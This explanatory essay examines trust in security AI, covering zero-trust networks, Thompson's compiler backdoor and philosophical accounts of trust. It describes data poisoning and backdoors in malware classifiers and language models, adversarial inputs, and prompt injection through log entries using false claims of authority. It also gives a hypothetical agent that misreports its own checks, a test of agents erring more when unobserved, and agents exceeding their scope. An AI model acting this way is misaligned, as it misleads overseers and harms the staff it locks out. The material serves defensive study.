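In "zero trust", the word has yet another meaning, something like access without a check. On many older office networks, a laptop could reach the file servers simply because it was plugged in inside the building. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), a guide from the American standards body NIST, rejects this practice. Under its approach, no device is trusted automatically because of its location on the network, and the system checks the user and the device before granting access to a resource.

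Under such a design, the AI tool would have to prove its identity before it could send an isolation command, and the firm would let it do little else. This makes it harder for an impostor to send commands in the tool's name. But the identity check does not show whether the tool is right about a particular laptop, and a tool that an attacker had corrupted could still pass it. A zero-trust network also has trusted components in Anderson's sense, including the software that grants or refuses each request, because the policy breaks if that software fails.

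### Thompson's compiler

Reading a trusted component's code may not be enough to find out whether it deserves that trust. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a computer runs.

Thompson's attack has three steps. The attacker first changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks login passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the change. So the attacker also makes the compiler add both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself. Finally, he builds this compiler once, installs it and deletes both changes from its source code.

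From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler is clean, so a suspicious engineer could read every line and find nothing, but the secret password still works. If she rebuilds the compiler from the clean source, she has to use the existing compiler, which puts the changes back.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, draws the general lesson that trust in software rests on layers nobody inspects, and that an attacker can hide unexpected behaviour where inspection stops. This weakens the idea that people can trust conventional programs because experts can read them, but doesn't destroy it, since defenders can sometimes move the point where inspection stops. David A. Wheeler developed a test in which an engineer builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to build the source code again, and compares the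 outcome with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the two match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden behaviour, so the engineer still has to trust the second compiler a little.

The analyst who audits the AI tool may be in a similar position to the engineer. If the tool writes the log she reads on Mondays, whoever has corrupted the tool may also control what she sees.

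### Which disagreements are only about words?

The firm trusts its tool to a fairly high degree on Ferrario's account, and the firm relies on the tool in the 2019 paper's terms. By Anderson's definition, the tool is a trusted component. These descriptions are compatible, and people who preferred different ones could still agree about what the tool may do, how often it fails and what the analyst checks.

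Part of the dispute over "trustworthy AI" is also about what the term means. Ferrario notes that the European Union's expert group lists respect for human agency, technical robustness and transparency among its principles. A system could meet all of these while people kept control of it, so someone who calls for trustworthy AI need not be asking anyone to give up control. Finding out whether buyers stop checking a product once it carries the label requires evidence about their behaviour, not just a definition.

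There is also real disagreement about how much to check. If 2 of the week's 200 isolations were mistakes, a random sample of 20 would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. With the same number of mistakes each week, the chance of finding at least one over four weeks is about 57%. At six minutes a case, the analyst could examine 100 isolations in ten hours, which would raise the weekly chance to about 75%. Checking that many would lower the firm's trust from 0.73 to 0.13 in Taddeo's 2010 model. Whether or not "trust" is the right name for that number, the firm has to decide whether to pay for the eight extra hours.

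Dykstra points out that organisations delegate to people within a system of accountability that software lacks. A colleague who approves a change can answer questions about it, and may face punishment if she was careless. She can say when she isn't sure, and she works slowly enough for audits and meetings to keep up. A manager who never looks at her work therefore keeps more control than he may realise, and he gives up more control if he allows an AI tool the same freedom.

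People can also disagree about what to check. The analyst's Monday list contains only laptops that the tool isolated, so the weekly check could go well for years while the tool missed an intruder on a laptop it left connected. Taddeo and colleagues worried most about this kind of failure. They imagined an attacker using a backdoor in a detection system to make sure that a particular attack goes unnoticed. If an intruder controls one of the roughly 19,800 laptops that the tool left alone, an analyst who checks 20 of them at random has about one chance in a thousand of picking it. The firm would learn more by staging harmless attacks and seeing whether the tool reacts.

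The firm also has to decide who should check the tool and what evidence they should use. Dykstra warns that a fluent explanation from an AI system can take the place of evidence, and recommends keeping the two separate. For the firm, this could mean comparing the tool's decisions with network records that another system collects. Someone also has to be able to understand those records. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo argue that transparency gives people little control when they depend heavily on the party they are supposed to monitor. A small firm without its own specialists may receive a full weekly report from its vendor and have no way to judge it.

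Such a firm could hire an outside auditor but probably wouldn't hire a second to check the first, so it would be trusting the auditor in something close to the 2019 sense. An organisation that adds controls to an AI system usually moves some of its trust to the people and tools that do the checking, and it needs evidence about them too.

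## Can software be trustworthy, or only reliable?

An outside auditor who does careless work can lose clients, damage her reputation or be sued, and she may feel ashamed of letting the firm down. The AI tool she audits has no reputation to protect and, as far as anyone knows, feels no shame. Some philosophers conclude from such differences that people can be trustworthy but software can only be reliable. If they are right, no amount of testing could make a security product trustworthy, because more evidence that it works would not remove those differences.

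### What does trust add to reliance?

Most philosophers who write about trust think it is reliance plus something more, which Durán and Pozzi call the "extra factor". Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the difference with a man who walks past a lecturer's door at five to twelve every day. The lecturer begins to treat this as her signal to go and teach. If he doesn't appear one day, she may be disappointed, but she has no complaint against him, because she was only relying on him. If he had promised to knock and then didn't, she could reasonably feel betrayed.

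Baier, who drew this distinction in 1986, thought that trust adds an expectation of goodwill to reliance. Someone who trusts a friend believes that he means her well, and feels betrayed if she discovers that he does not. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any particular goodwill from her. Karen Jones later proposed responsiveness, meaning that a trustworthy person treats being counted on to do something as a reason to do it. Katherine Hawley held that trusting someone means believing that he has made a commitment and relying on him to keep it.

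Suppose a firm uses two pieces of security software. One is a malware detector that blocks files it scores as harmful. The other is an AI agent that can disable employees' accounts and writes a short explanation each time it does. One week, the detector misses a script hidden in a spreadsheet, and the script encrypts the firm's invoices. The same week, the agent disables the payroll manager's account on payday. It writes that it compared her login with her travel records, but the log shows that it never opened them. When she complains, it writes a fluent apology.

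Hardly anyone would say the detector had betrayed the firm. The agent's behaviour looks more like that of a colleague who lied, and the payroll manager may well feel betrayed. The dispute is partly about whether that feeling could be appropriate.

### Why Ryan thinks AI can only be reliable

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) divides trust into five parts. If Ann trusts Ben to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent, and is vulnerable if he fails. He could also betray her, which is worse than disappointing her, and she expects him to act from a suitable motive. Ryan thinks AI can meet the first three conditions. The firm was confident in its detector, had some reason to think it competent, and lost its invoices when the detector failed.

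Ryan argues that AI cannot be trusted on either affective or normative accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trustee to act from goodwill, which an AI system lacks because it feels nothing and does not care whether anyone is counting on it. Programming it to imitate an emotional reaction would not change this. Normative accounts require the trustee to understand what they owe the other person and to be a proper target of blame if they fail, and Ryan holds that AI cannot bear responsibility. Rational accounts leave motives out and treat trust as a prediction based on evidence. AI can satisfy these, but Ryan says they describe reliance, not trust.

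By this standard, much of the 2019 argument was about reliance. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi define trustworthiness without mentioning motives, so Ryan could accept their warning and rephrase it as a warning against unsupervised reliance.

Ryan supports his view with an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave, so he is reliable, yet few people would call him trustworthy. He would count as trustworthy on a rational account of trust, and Ryan takes this as a reason to reject that account.

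The employer's motive also matters in practice, apart from the meaning of the word, because it is evidence of how he would behave if the law changed or if nobody could find out. Managers often use this kind of evidence about people. They may leave a conscientious analyst alone with sensitive systems because they think her honesty does not depend on the cameras. If the detector has no motives, the firm needs other evidence of how the detector will behave in conditions that nobody has recorded, mainly from testing it in those conditions.

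O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, observed that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about reliability but may differ about whom to trust. People can also decide to trust someone despite a poor record, as they do when they sign a peace treaty with an old enemy. A human colleague who had locked out the payroll manager might deserve another chance after a sincere apology, which would suggest that she understood her mistake. The agent's apology is very weak evidence that it will act differently next time, so the firm needs to find out why the agent misreported its checks, change something and retest the agent.

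Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. A malware detector fits that description better than an agent built on a general language model. But anyone who wants to exempt the agent from Ryan's argument still has to show that it has feelings or is responsible for what it does, and its greater flexibility alone does not establish either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted because it is implausible, meaning that the conditions it needs do not exist. If Ryan is right, trust in security AI is unwarranted in this sense. But that gives the firm no reason to supervise the detector more closely, just as a bicycle lock's inability to have goodwill gives its owner no reason to stand guard over it.

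### Could a penalty make software answerable?

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, a report by Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues (2021) for a task force of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), includes a section by Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology. She argues that trust is a relationship between peers who cannot micromanage one another. People hold each other responsible through the threat of losing money, status or liberty. In her view, no such penalty would motivate an AI system to improve its behaviour, so only its developers and users can be held responsible.

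Her claim about peers seems too narrow. Patients trust surgeons who know far more than they do, and small children trust their parents. Perhaps she means only that both parties must be moral and legal agents, in which case her argument depends on the claim about penalties. Developers often train systems with numerical penalties for unwanted outputs, but these change the system's weights without threatening it with the loss of anything it values. If the firm switches off the agent after the payroll mistake, it protects other employees but gives the agent no reason to be more careful.

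The larger difficulty is that Potter's employer responds to penalties but is not trustworthy. A thoroughly honest analyst might behave just as well with no penalty to fear. So being deterrable does not seem to be enough for trustworthiness, or obviously necessary for it. Bryson's argument works better as an argument about accountability. Dykstra (2026) contrasts colleagues, who can answer for a change they approve, with software, which cannot, and this contrast supports Bryson on that point.

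Bryson is also worried about how people treat software that seems intelligent. She writes that AI developers sometimes fail even to record the settings that produced their main results, and suspects this is because they expect an intelligent system to learn for itself, as a person would. Companies may also claim that a neural network is as unknowable as a brain. She replies that people chose the type of model, the training data and the tests used to decide when the network was good enough to release, and that an auditor can examine all of those choices.

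This answers part of the 2019 complaint about opacity. The firm may never learn what a particular weight in its malware detector does, but it can ask the vendor whether the test files included spreadsheets with scripts. Such records could expose careless work, though they would not rule out a backdoor. For the same reason, Bryson objects to consultants who present AI as a kind of employee that human staff must train and work with. Staff who think of the agent as a colleague may give it the benefit of the doubt, and she thinks they will then be less alert to security risks.

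### Taddeo's remark about virtue

Another section of Pupillo and colleagues' report, by Taddeo, largely repeats the 2019 argument but adds a reason for distinguishing reliability from trustworthiness. She writes that a trustee has the opportunity to act against the truster's wishes and takes into account the value of the trust placed in him, so equating trustworthiness with reliability "removes the virtue from being trustworthy".

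An analyst who turns down a bribe because her colleagues depend on her deserves credit, whereas the detector deserves none for blocking a file it was never tempted to let through. This plausibly explains why people admire trustworthiness, but it fits badly with the 2019 definition, which Taddeo keeps in the same section. By that definition, a program with a tiny failure rate and little at stake could be highly trustworthy without having any virtue.

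Better evidence could overturn the 2019 conclusion, but it could not make a program virtuous. The argument from evidence doesn't depend on the remark about virtue, and it is more useful to a security team because it identifies something the team could find out.

### Trust that applies only to AI

According to *Caveat Usor*, a short paper that takes a middle position, many philosophers think that people can rely on AI but not trust it. The paper includes Ryan and Ori Freiman in this group, whose 2022 paper *Making sense of the conceptual nonsense 'trustworthy AI'* takes its title from Metzinger's complaint. But there may be several kinds of trust, and AI may be a suitable object for some of them.

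Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives or moral obligations, and they distinguish trust in AI from trust in people. But they argue that both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, which gives the person who trusts some assurance when she is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. When a colleague holds a rickety ladder for her, part of that assurance comes from his moral obligation not to let her fall on purpose. With an AI system, it comes from ethical features such as fairness and transparency, and from human oversight.

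They use the example of skin cancer detection software, which may do very well in tests but badly on dark skin because the training and test images under-represented it. The firm's malware detector could have a similar fault. Suppose it handles 99.9% of harmless files correctly but keeps blocking the screen reader that three blind employees, among a staff of 2,000, need for their jobs. The average hardly changes, so a team that looks only at it will miss the problem. For the agent, Zanotti and colleagues would presumably want the payroll manager to receive a true explanation and have a person to appeal to.

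These are sensible demands, but the firm could make them under the heading "reliable and fair". Zanotti and colleagues reject the suggestion that reliance could include ethical requirements, for two main reasons. They argue that including them might encourage people to leave ethics to designers, and that the concept of reliance does not capture risk and vulnerability. Neither reason is very convincing. A list of requirements for trustworthy AI can become a designer's checklist just as easily, and people can be at risk when they rely on something without trusting it, as a climber might rely on a rope.

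Unlike the colleague at the foot of the ladder, who has an obligation of his own, a detector has only the constraints that its makers built into it. Those constraints also give less assurance in security, because an attacker who alters the detector may remove them.

### Trust as not asking

According to Nguyen, trusting something can simply mean relying on it without asking whether it will work. A walker trusts the pavement in this sense when she relies on it while thinking about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still relies on the ground, but she doesn't trust it, because she looks carefully before each step. This kind of trust is a general disposition, so it comes in degrees, and someone can occasionally question a thing and still trust it.

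Ryan would object that the ground cannot betray anyone. Nguyen agrees that a feeling of betrayal is a sign of trust but points out that people speak of being betrayed by a rope, the ground or their own failing memory. He explains that they had made these things part of how they act, much as they use their own hands. He regards this as one form of trust, alongside the kind between people, and does not claim that ropes deserve moral criticism.

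In this sense, people can trust a malware detector. An employee who opens an attachment because nothing blocked it has probably not thought about the detector. People can also trust the agent, and a fluent explanation may make them more likely to do so by answering their questions before they ask.

Trust in Nguyen's sense is an attitude, so staff can trust an agent even when the firm has controls that would make its delegation mere reliance in the 2019 sense. For example, if the firm logs everything the agent does but staff have not opened the log for six months, they trust the agent in Nguyen's sense, and the log is not working as a control. To find out whether staff trust the agent, a manager would have to look at how they behave, perhaps by counting how often they open the log or overrule the agent.

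Durán and Pozzi raise an objection that applies to any view of this kind, though they direct it at earlier work by Ferrario and co-authors, in which trust begins once a user stops monitoring a system. People rely on many things they never monitor, so it is not clear why stopping monitoring should turn reliance into trust. Ferrario's 2025 account avoids the objection by holding that every case of reliance involves some degree of trust. But this makes the disagreement with Ryan largely verbal, because what Ryan calls mere reliance would then already include trust.

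Nguyen claims that people with limited time and attention often cannot do without unquestioning trust, not that such trust is always wise. *Caveat Usor* recommends combining it with vigilance, a disposition to start asking questions again when signs of a malfunction appear. Vigilance in this sense does not include actively looking for such signs, because that would be incompatible with trust.

This advice would work well if the detector suddenly blocked half the firm's files, but it would fail against a backdoor. A security team therefore also has to search for hidden problems. The firm could divide the work by having analysts on shift use the detector without questioning it while a separate tester tries to fool it. The analysts would then trust the detector in Nguyen's sense, although the firm as a whole would not.

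### Does a malware detector have obligations?

Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill or character require too human a psychology. They think it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, even though it has no goodwill. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. According to Choi's summary in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, a system has an obligation to do a task if the task is its design function or its etiological function, which is a function acquired through a history of success. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped the animals that had them and partly explains why hearts still exist.

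The designer's intentions alone do not determine what a system ought to do. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The system works as designed, but it still ought to recognise those tumours, and it is less trustworthy than a system that can.

The same could be true of the firm's malware detector. If the vendor never designed it to examine scripts inside spreadsheets, the vendor can truthfully say that the product worked as intended while the firm was losing its invoices. The firm can reply that a malware detector ought to catch common kinds of malware, even if its specification doesn't mention them.

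Trustworthiness in this sense is a disposition, so a detector with a backdoor lacks it even if its record is perfect. However, the definition does not help anyone find the backdoor.

Their account also allows for degrees of trustworthiness. The context determines how trustworthy a system must be to be called "trustworthy" outright, because it sets which tasks matter and how strongly the system must be disposed to do them. A hospital and a hobbyist could therefore give different answers about whether the same detector is trustworthy without contradicting each other.

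Simion and Kelp's account is harder to apply to the agent. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter 2023) finds the account promising for cancer classifiers, which acquire the function of representing something, but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to AI systems with other kinds of function. A malware detector resembles a cancer classifier, since it represents a file as harmful or harmless, but an agent that disables a user's account does more than represent something. A new agent may also have no history of success, so its obligations would have to come from its design, which may include conflicting functions, such as keeping intruders out and letting employees work. On payday, the firm might prefer to leave a suspicious payroll account open for ten minutes while somebody rings its owner. The agent's function does not settle which obligation comes first, so someone has to decide.

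Simion and Kelp's account of trustworthiness may, as a sceptic could say, be only reliability with a better description of what the software ought to do, but that description is useful. A team that lists what a malware detector ought to catch before reading the vendor's specification may notice that the specification omits spreadsheets.

### Are readable explanations a sign of good intentions?

Some philosophers defend trust in AI by attributing a weak form of agency to it. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Starke and colleagues that begins with the Berlin key, which its user cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps ensure that people lock the door, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense, and they think AI systems can be agents in the same way. They judge a system by its reliability, its competence and its intentions, again in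 a weak sense. If a system is highly interpretable, they argue, people have good reason to trust its intentions.

For a simple malware detector, this is fairly harmless. If the detector uses a short list of rules, an expert can read them and see what it will block. But the agent's explanations are further output from the same system, and the one about the payroll account was clear, relevant and false. If the firm had treated clear explanations as a sign of good intentions, that one would have wrongly increased its trust in the agent.

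Chen, whom Durán and Pozzi also discuss, proposes "trust-responsiveness", a disposition to prove reliable when others trust the system. This resembles Jones's responsiveness without the human motive. The idea matters little for a malware detector, which will normally give a file the same score whether or not anyone is checking. But an agent's behaviour could depend on how closely people supervise it, because the instructions and messages it reads may indicate whether a person will review its work.

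A security team could test whether an AI agent makes more mistakes when told that nobody will check its work, without settling whether the agent has intentions. The team might give the agent the same 200 old alerts twice, once with a note that an analyst will check every decision and once with a note that nobody will. If the agent wrongly closed alerts for 4 attacks in the first run and 15 in the second, the firm would have a strong reason to repeat the test and, if the gap persisted, to keep checking the agent's decisions.

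Durán and Pozzi doubt that minimal agency is enough for real trust, because it leaves open whether an AI system could be responsible for anything. A Berlin key, for example, may have minimal agency, but it isn't responsible for a burglary.

### Can trust in the vendor do the work?

If people cannot trust the software, perhaps they can trust the company that sells it. In Ryan's example, eBay's customers rely on the website and its algorithms, but they trust the company to deal with fraud. Durán and Pozzi report Sutrop's view that talk of trust in AI is always really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Nickel's view is less clear-cut. A doctor may hand some of her discretion to an AI system and expect it to work as it should, but the moral obligation falls on its makers, and she trusts them through the system.

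These views explain the payroll manager's anger reasonably well. She can blame the vendor for selling an agent that misreports its own checks, and her employer for letting it disable accounts. Andreas Matthias has argued that blaming anyone for what a learning system does would be unfair, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies already have a duty to sell products that do not harm people, and that they should not escape it because a product surprised them. He thinks it would be good if holding them to this duty made them more cautious.

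Even so, a trustworthy vendor can supply an unsafe tool. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, and she learns little about this from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, after a malware detector is installed, the firm using it may loosen its threshold, an update may fail, or an intruder may change it, all without the vendor knowing. As Durán and Pozzi note, its makers may also be unable to foresee how it will behave once it has learned from new data. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) therefore requires both that the technology is reliable and that the other agents involved are trustworthy.

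Unlike software, vendors respond to penalties. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance a year of a serious failure that costs the customer £2m. Better testing would cost the vendor £3m a year and halve that chance, preventing ten failures a year on average. If the contracts limit compensation to £100,000 a failure, the testing saves the vendor only £1m a year, less than it costs. If the vendor has to pay the full £2m, the testing saves it £20m a year. A vendor might pay for the testing anyway to protect its reputation, but customers can still learn something from the compensation clause about how much care to expect.

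A vendor that tests only because of such clauses is in the same position as Potter's employer. The firm can rely on the vendor but, in Ryan's sense, should not trust it. This distinction often makes no practical difference, but it matters when the vendor discovers a backdoor that no customer has noticed. Telling customers could bring claims for compensation, so a vendor that cares only about penalties may keep quiet. Customers then need either an honest vendor or a way to punish silence, and punishment works only if somebody eventually finds out.

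The firm is in a similar position towards its staff. The payroll manager did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it. She depends on her employer to restrict what it may do, to restore her account quickly and to admit the mistake.

### What would the firm do differently?

Much of this dispute does not affect how a security team should evaluate the malware detector. Analysts would want the same tests whether they called it reliable or trustworthy. The team can safely leave open whether a machine can betray anyone and whether trustworthiness requires virtue.

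Whether the firm adopts Bryson's position or a weak-agency view could affect what happens to the agent after payday. If the firm accepts that responsibility always lies with people, it will ignore the agent's apology and ask who gave it permission to disable accounts and who should have checked its explanations. If the firm takes readable explanations as evidence of good intentions, it may restore the agent's permissions too early. The first approach is safer, and the firm can follow it without agreeing that trust in AI is impossible.

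On Simion and Kelp's account, the firm would test whether a product does what it ought to do, and not only what the vendor promised. On Nguyen's, the firm would also watch whether people still question the detector. After the bad week, the managers would ask why it missed the spreadsheet and when anyone had last considered that it might.

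## Can a security AI be compromised while it still appears to work?

When the firm's malware detector missed the spreadsheet, the encrypted invoices made the failure obvious. Taddeo and colleagues' 2019 argument is mostly about failures that nobody notices. They wrote that earlier cyber attacks mainly stole data or broke systems, whereas newer attacks on AI aim to take control of a system and change its behaviour. If such attacks work against security products, a detector could let one intruder through while its monthly statistics look normal.

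### What an attacker has to influence

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. It can make the system perform worse or create a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears. Someone who controls the training process, such as a dishonest supplier, can also create a backdoor without changing the data.

An attacker can deceive a security AI without altering it. One way is to use a deceptive input, which researchers usually call an adversarial example, such as a harmful file changed so that the classifier labels it harmless even though it still does its damage. Another is prompt injection, which works because a language model receives the security team's instructions and the attacker's words as a single stream of text.

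| Attack | What the attacker needs to influence | Does the system itself change? | Does accuracy on ordinary inputs fall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning that degrades the system | Training data | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor | Training data or the training process | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Deceptive input | The file under examination | No | No |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | No | No |

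A firm can check that its installed detector is identical to the version the vendor shipped. That check would reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor already in the shipped version. It also doesn't help against deceptive inputs or prompt injection, because these attacks leave the product unchanged.

### The examples from 2019

Taddeo and colleagues took their examples from outside cybersecurity. In one study of an AI system for drug dosage, adding 8% erroneous data changed the dose by 75.06% for half the patients. In another, researchers 3-D printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle. Besides the stop sign with a sticker, the paper mentioned specially made glasses that caused an image recognition system to misidentify the wearer. It suggested that a similar trick might get an intruder past a building's entry control system.

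None of these systems was a security product. The examples show that people can mislead learning systems, but attacking a malware classifier could be harder in some ways and easier in others. It could be harder because an altered program still has to run, while someone altering a photograph can change any pixel slightly. It could be easier because security companies collect many of their training files from the public, which includes attackers.

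### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied how an attacker could corrupt a malware classifier through its training data. Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and they get many of them from platforms where anyone can submit a file. The attacker can't choose the labels, because existing antivirus products supply them, so the team considered an attack in which every label is correct. The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of properties, and the classifier learns to treat that combination as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker later gives malware the same combination so that the classifier will judge it harmless.

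The team used EMBER, a public dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows programs by 2,351 features each. In the most successful attack on one common type of classifier, 6,000 poisoned examples, equal to 1% of the 600,000-program training set, carried a trigger made of eight features. When the team added the trigger to malware that an uncorrupted classifier had recognised, the corrupted classifier recognised less than 3% of it. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

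A customer would struggle to notice a change that small. The uncorrupted classifier misjudged about 1.4% of files, or roughly 140 in a test of 10,000. Testing a different random sample of files would typically change that count by about a dozen, which is more than the backdoor changed it.

This attacker knew the classifier and could set any feature. The attack was weaker under more realistic restrictions. The team found only 17 features that its tool could change in any Windows program without breaking it. An attacker limited to those 17, with no access to the real classifier, still hid about 45% of the marked malware. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a stealthier trigger, recognition fell by about 11% with 1% poisoning and by about 40% with 4%. Even these weaker attacks would be useful to a criminal who can try several times, though the classifier would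 still detect much of the marked malware.

*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that vendors regularly update with newly collected files. The attacker can see the detector's scores but not its workings, and cannot change any labels. He first alters harmless programs so that the detector scores them as more like malware, then adds the trigger. The programs keep their harmless labels, which encourages the updated detector to treat the trigger as the sign that a program is harmless. This worked much better than adding the trigger alone, especially when there were few poisoned programs, and accuracy on clean files held up. Vendors update their detectors because malware keeps changing, and each update gives attackers another chance to poison them.

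False labels make poisoning more effective. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, even though mislabelled malware made up only 0.5% of the training data.

An attacker may be able to get training data mislabelled without breaking into anything. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, exploited antivirus products' tendency to flag known malicious fragments even where the fragments can do nothing. Harmless Android apps containing such fragments therefore enter training sets as malware. In experiments with about 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced detection performance by 15% when the detectors had to keep false alarms low. Poisoning 0.015%, or about six apps in 40,000, could make a detector misclassify one particular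 harmless app as malware while its overall performance held up. A competitor could use this to damage another developer's reputation.

### Malware that looks harmless

An attacker who cannot influence the training data can still alter his own files to evade detection. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes an experiment with data from 3,799 Windows programs, in which a detector caught 87.5% of the malware. After the researchers added 20 harmless-looking entries to each malicious program, the detector caught 30%. They also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 70 commercial antivirus products. The number of products that flagged the files fell by an average of 54.5%.

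Some published success rates make attacks look more effective than they were. Košťál and Jureček built a collection of altered malware and reported that 98.35% of one set of 44,347 files evaded the EMBER classifier. But the classifier had recognised only 42.1% of the malware used to make that set, so it would have missed more than half of the files even without the alterations. The alterations cut detection from roughly 42% to under 2%, which is still a severe loss.

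A tool that evades one security product may not evade another. Košťál and Jureček describe a tool that evaded EMBER in 53.84% of cases but commercial antivirus products in only 2.31% on average. The makers of a different tool reported success rates above 92% against two commercial products. A vendor whose product withstands the first tool has therefore learned little about how the product would fare against the second.

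### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of a model's training text. If that were necessary, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever their input contained a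 trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular work, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters for security vendors that fine-tune general models.

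The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial SOC assistant. A backdoor that made an assistant dismiss alerts about only one intruder would be more complicated than one that produces gibberish, and might need many more documents. Developers also train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive this. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The leading commercial models probably also have far more than 13 billion parameters, though the results so far give no reason to think that size alone would protect them.

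### Assistants that read attackers' words

An attacker may be able to compromise an assistant that reads security logs by leaving a message for it in the logs, without having to poison it. A web server typically records the address each visitor requests and a description of the visitor's browser. The visitor's software supplies both, so an attacker can put the message in the same request as the attack.

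*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how well text injection works on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four kinds of injected text and four levels of protection gave 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 synthetic entries, 120 of which recorded attacks.

Crude injected commands to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to classify an attack as harmless, so it could evidently recognise the attacks. But with no protection in place, false claims that security staff had already cleared the entry led it to classify 68% of attacks as harmless.

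Summaries were easier to corrupt. Without protection, text that imitated the end of the log and then an official verdict corrupted 96% of them. By the researchers' count, these summaries rarely called the attack harmless outright. Instead, they left it out, played it down or stated that no action was needed. An organisation that checked only for wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

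Simple protective measures reduced the average attack success rate across all tasks and texts from 26.6% to 11.8%. The rates for a current product could be higher or lower. Newer models may resist the same texts better, and the synthetic logs lacked the clutter of real ones. However, the attacker in the experiment could not refine the message after seeing how the model responded, and the model had no tools, so a successful message could only produce bad advice. An agent with permission to disable accounts could do more damage.

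Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier published research. It predicted that crude commands would make an unprotected model misclassify 92% of attacks, but the real figure was zero. Test results can apparently go out of date quickly. A vendor that tested GPT-4o mini only against the crude commands would have found no failures and missed its vulnerability to false claims of authority.

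People fall for false claims of authority too. Dykstra points out that security teams already treat such deception as an attack and train staff to resist it. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer it. Dykstra thinks attackers can reach agents more easily and in more ways than they can reach people.

In tests in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope with no attacker involved, a source of doubt that the 2019 paper did not consider. However, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the safeguards normally present in deployment were intentionally switched off.

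### Why can't testers try every trigger?

A firm that suspects a backdoor in its malware classifier might try to find the trigger by brute force. In the experiment by Severi and colleagues, the trigger used eight of the 2,351 features. The number of ways to choose eight features is

2,351! ÷ (8! × 2,343!) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

Testing every choice of features at a rate of a million per second would take about 725 million years, even if each feature had only one value to try.

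The number of possible triggers falls sharply if the tester knows more about the attacker's limits. The team's tool could change 17 features, and eight of them can be chosen in only 24,310 ways. If each feature had ten possible values, that would make about 2.4 trillion triggers, which the same laboratory could test in 28 days. With 1,000 possible values for each feature, the search would take about 770 trillion years. Exhaustive testing is therefore feasible only when the tester can be confident of very tight limits on the trigger. It is infeasible for language models, since a vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages.

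Random testing takes much less effort, but an attacker can choose a trigger that it will almost certainly miss. Testers can also look for signs of a backdoor in the model's weights or its training data, which sometimes works.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a clever search may miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and later sells applicants advice on which small details to change so that the bank approves their loans. The classifier is accurate when the bank tests it, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the bank has no practical way to discover the backdoor.

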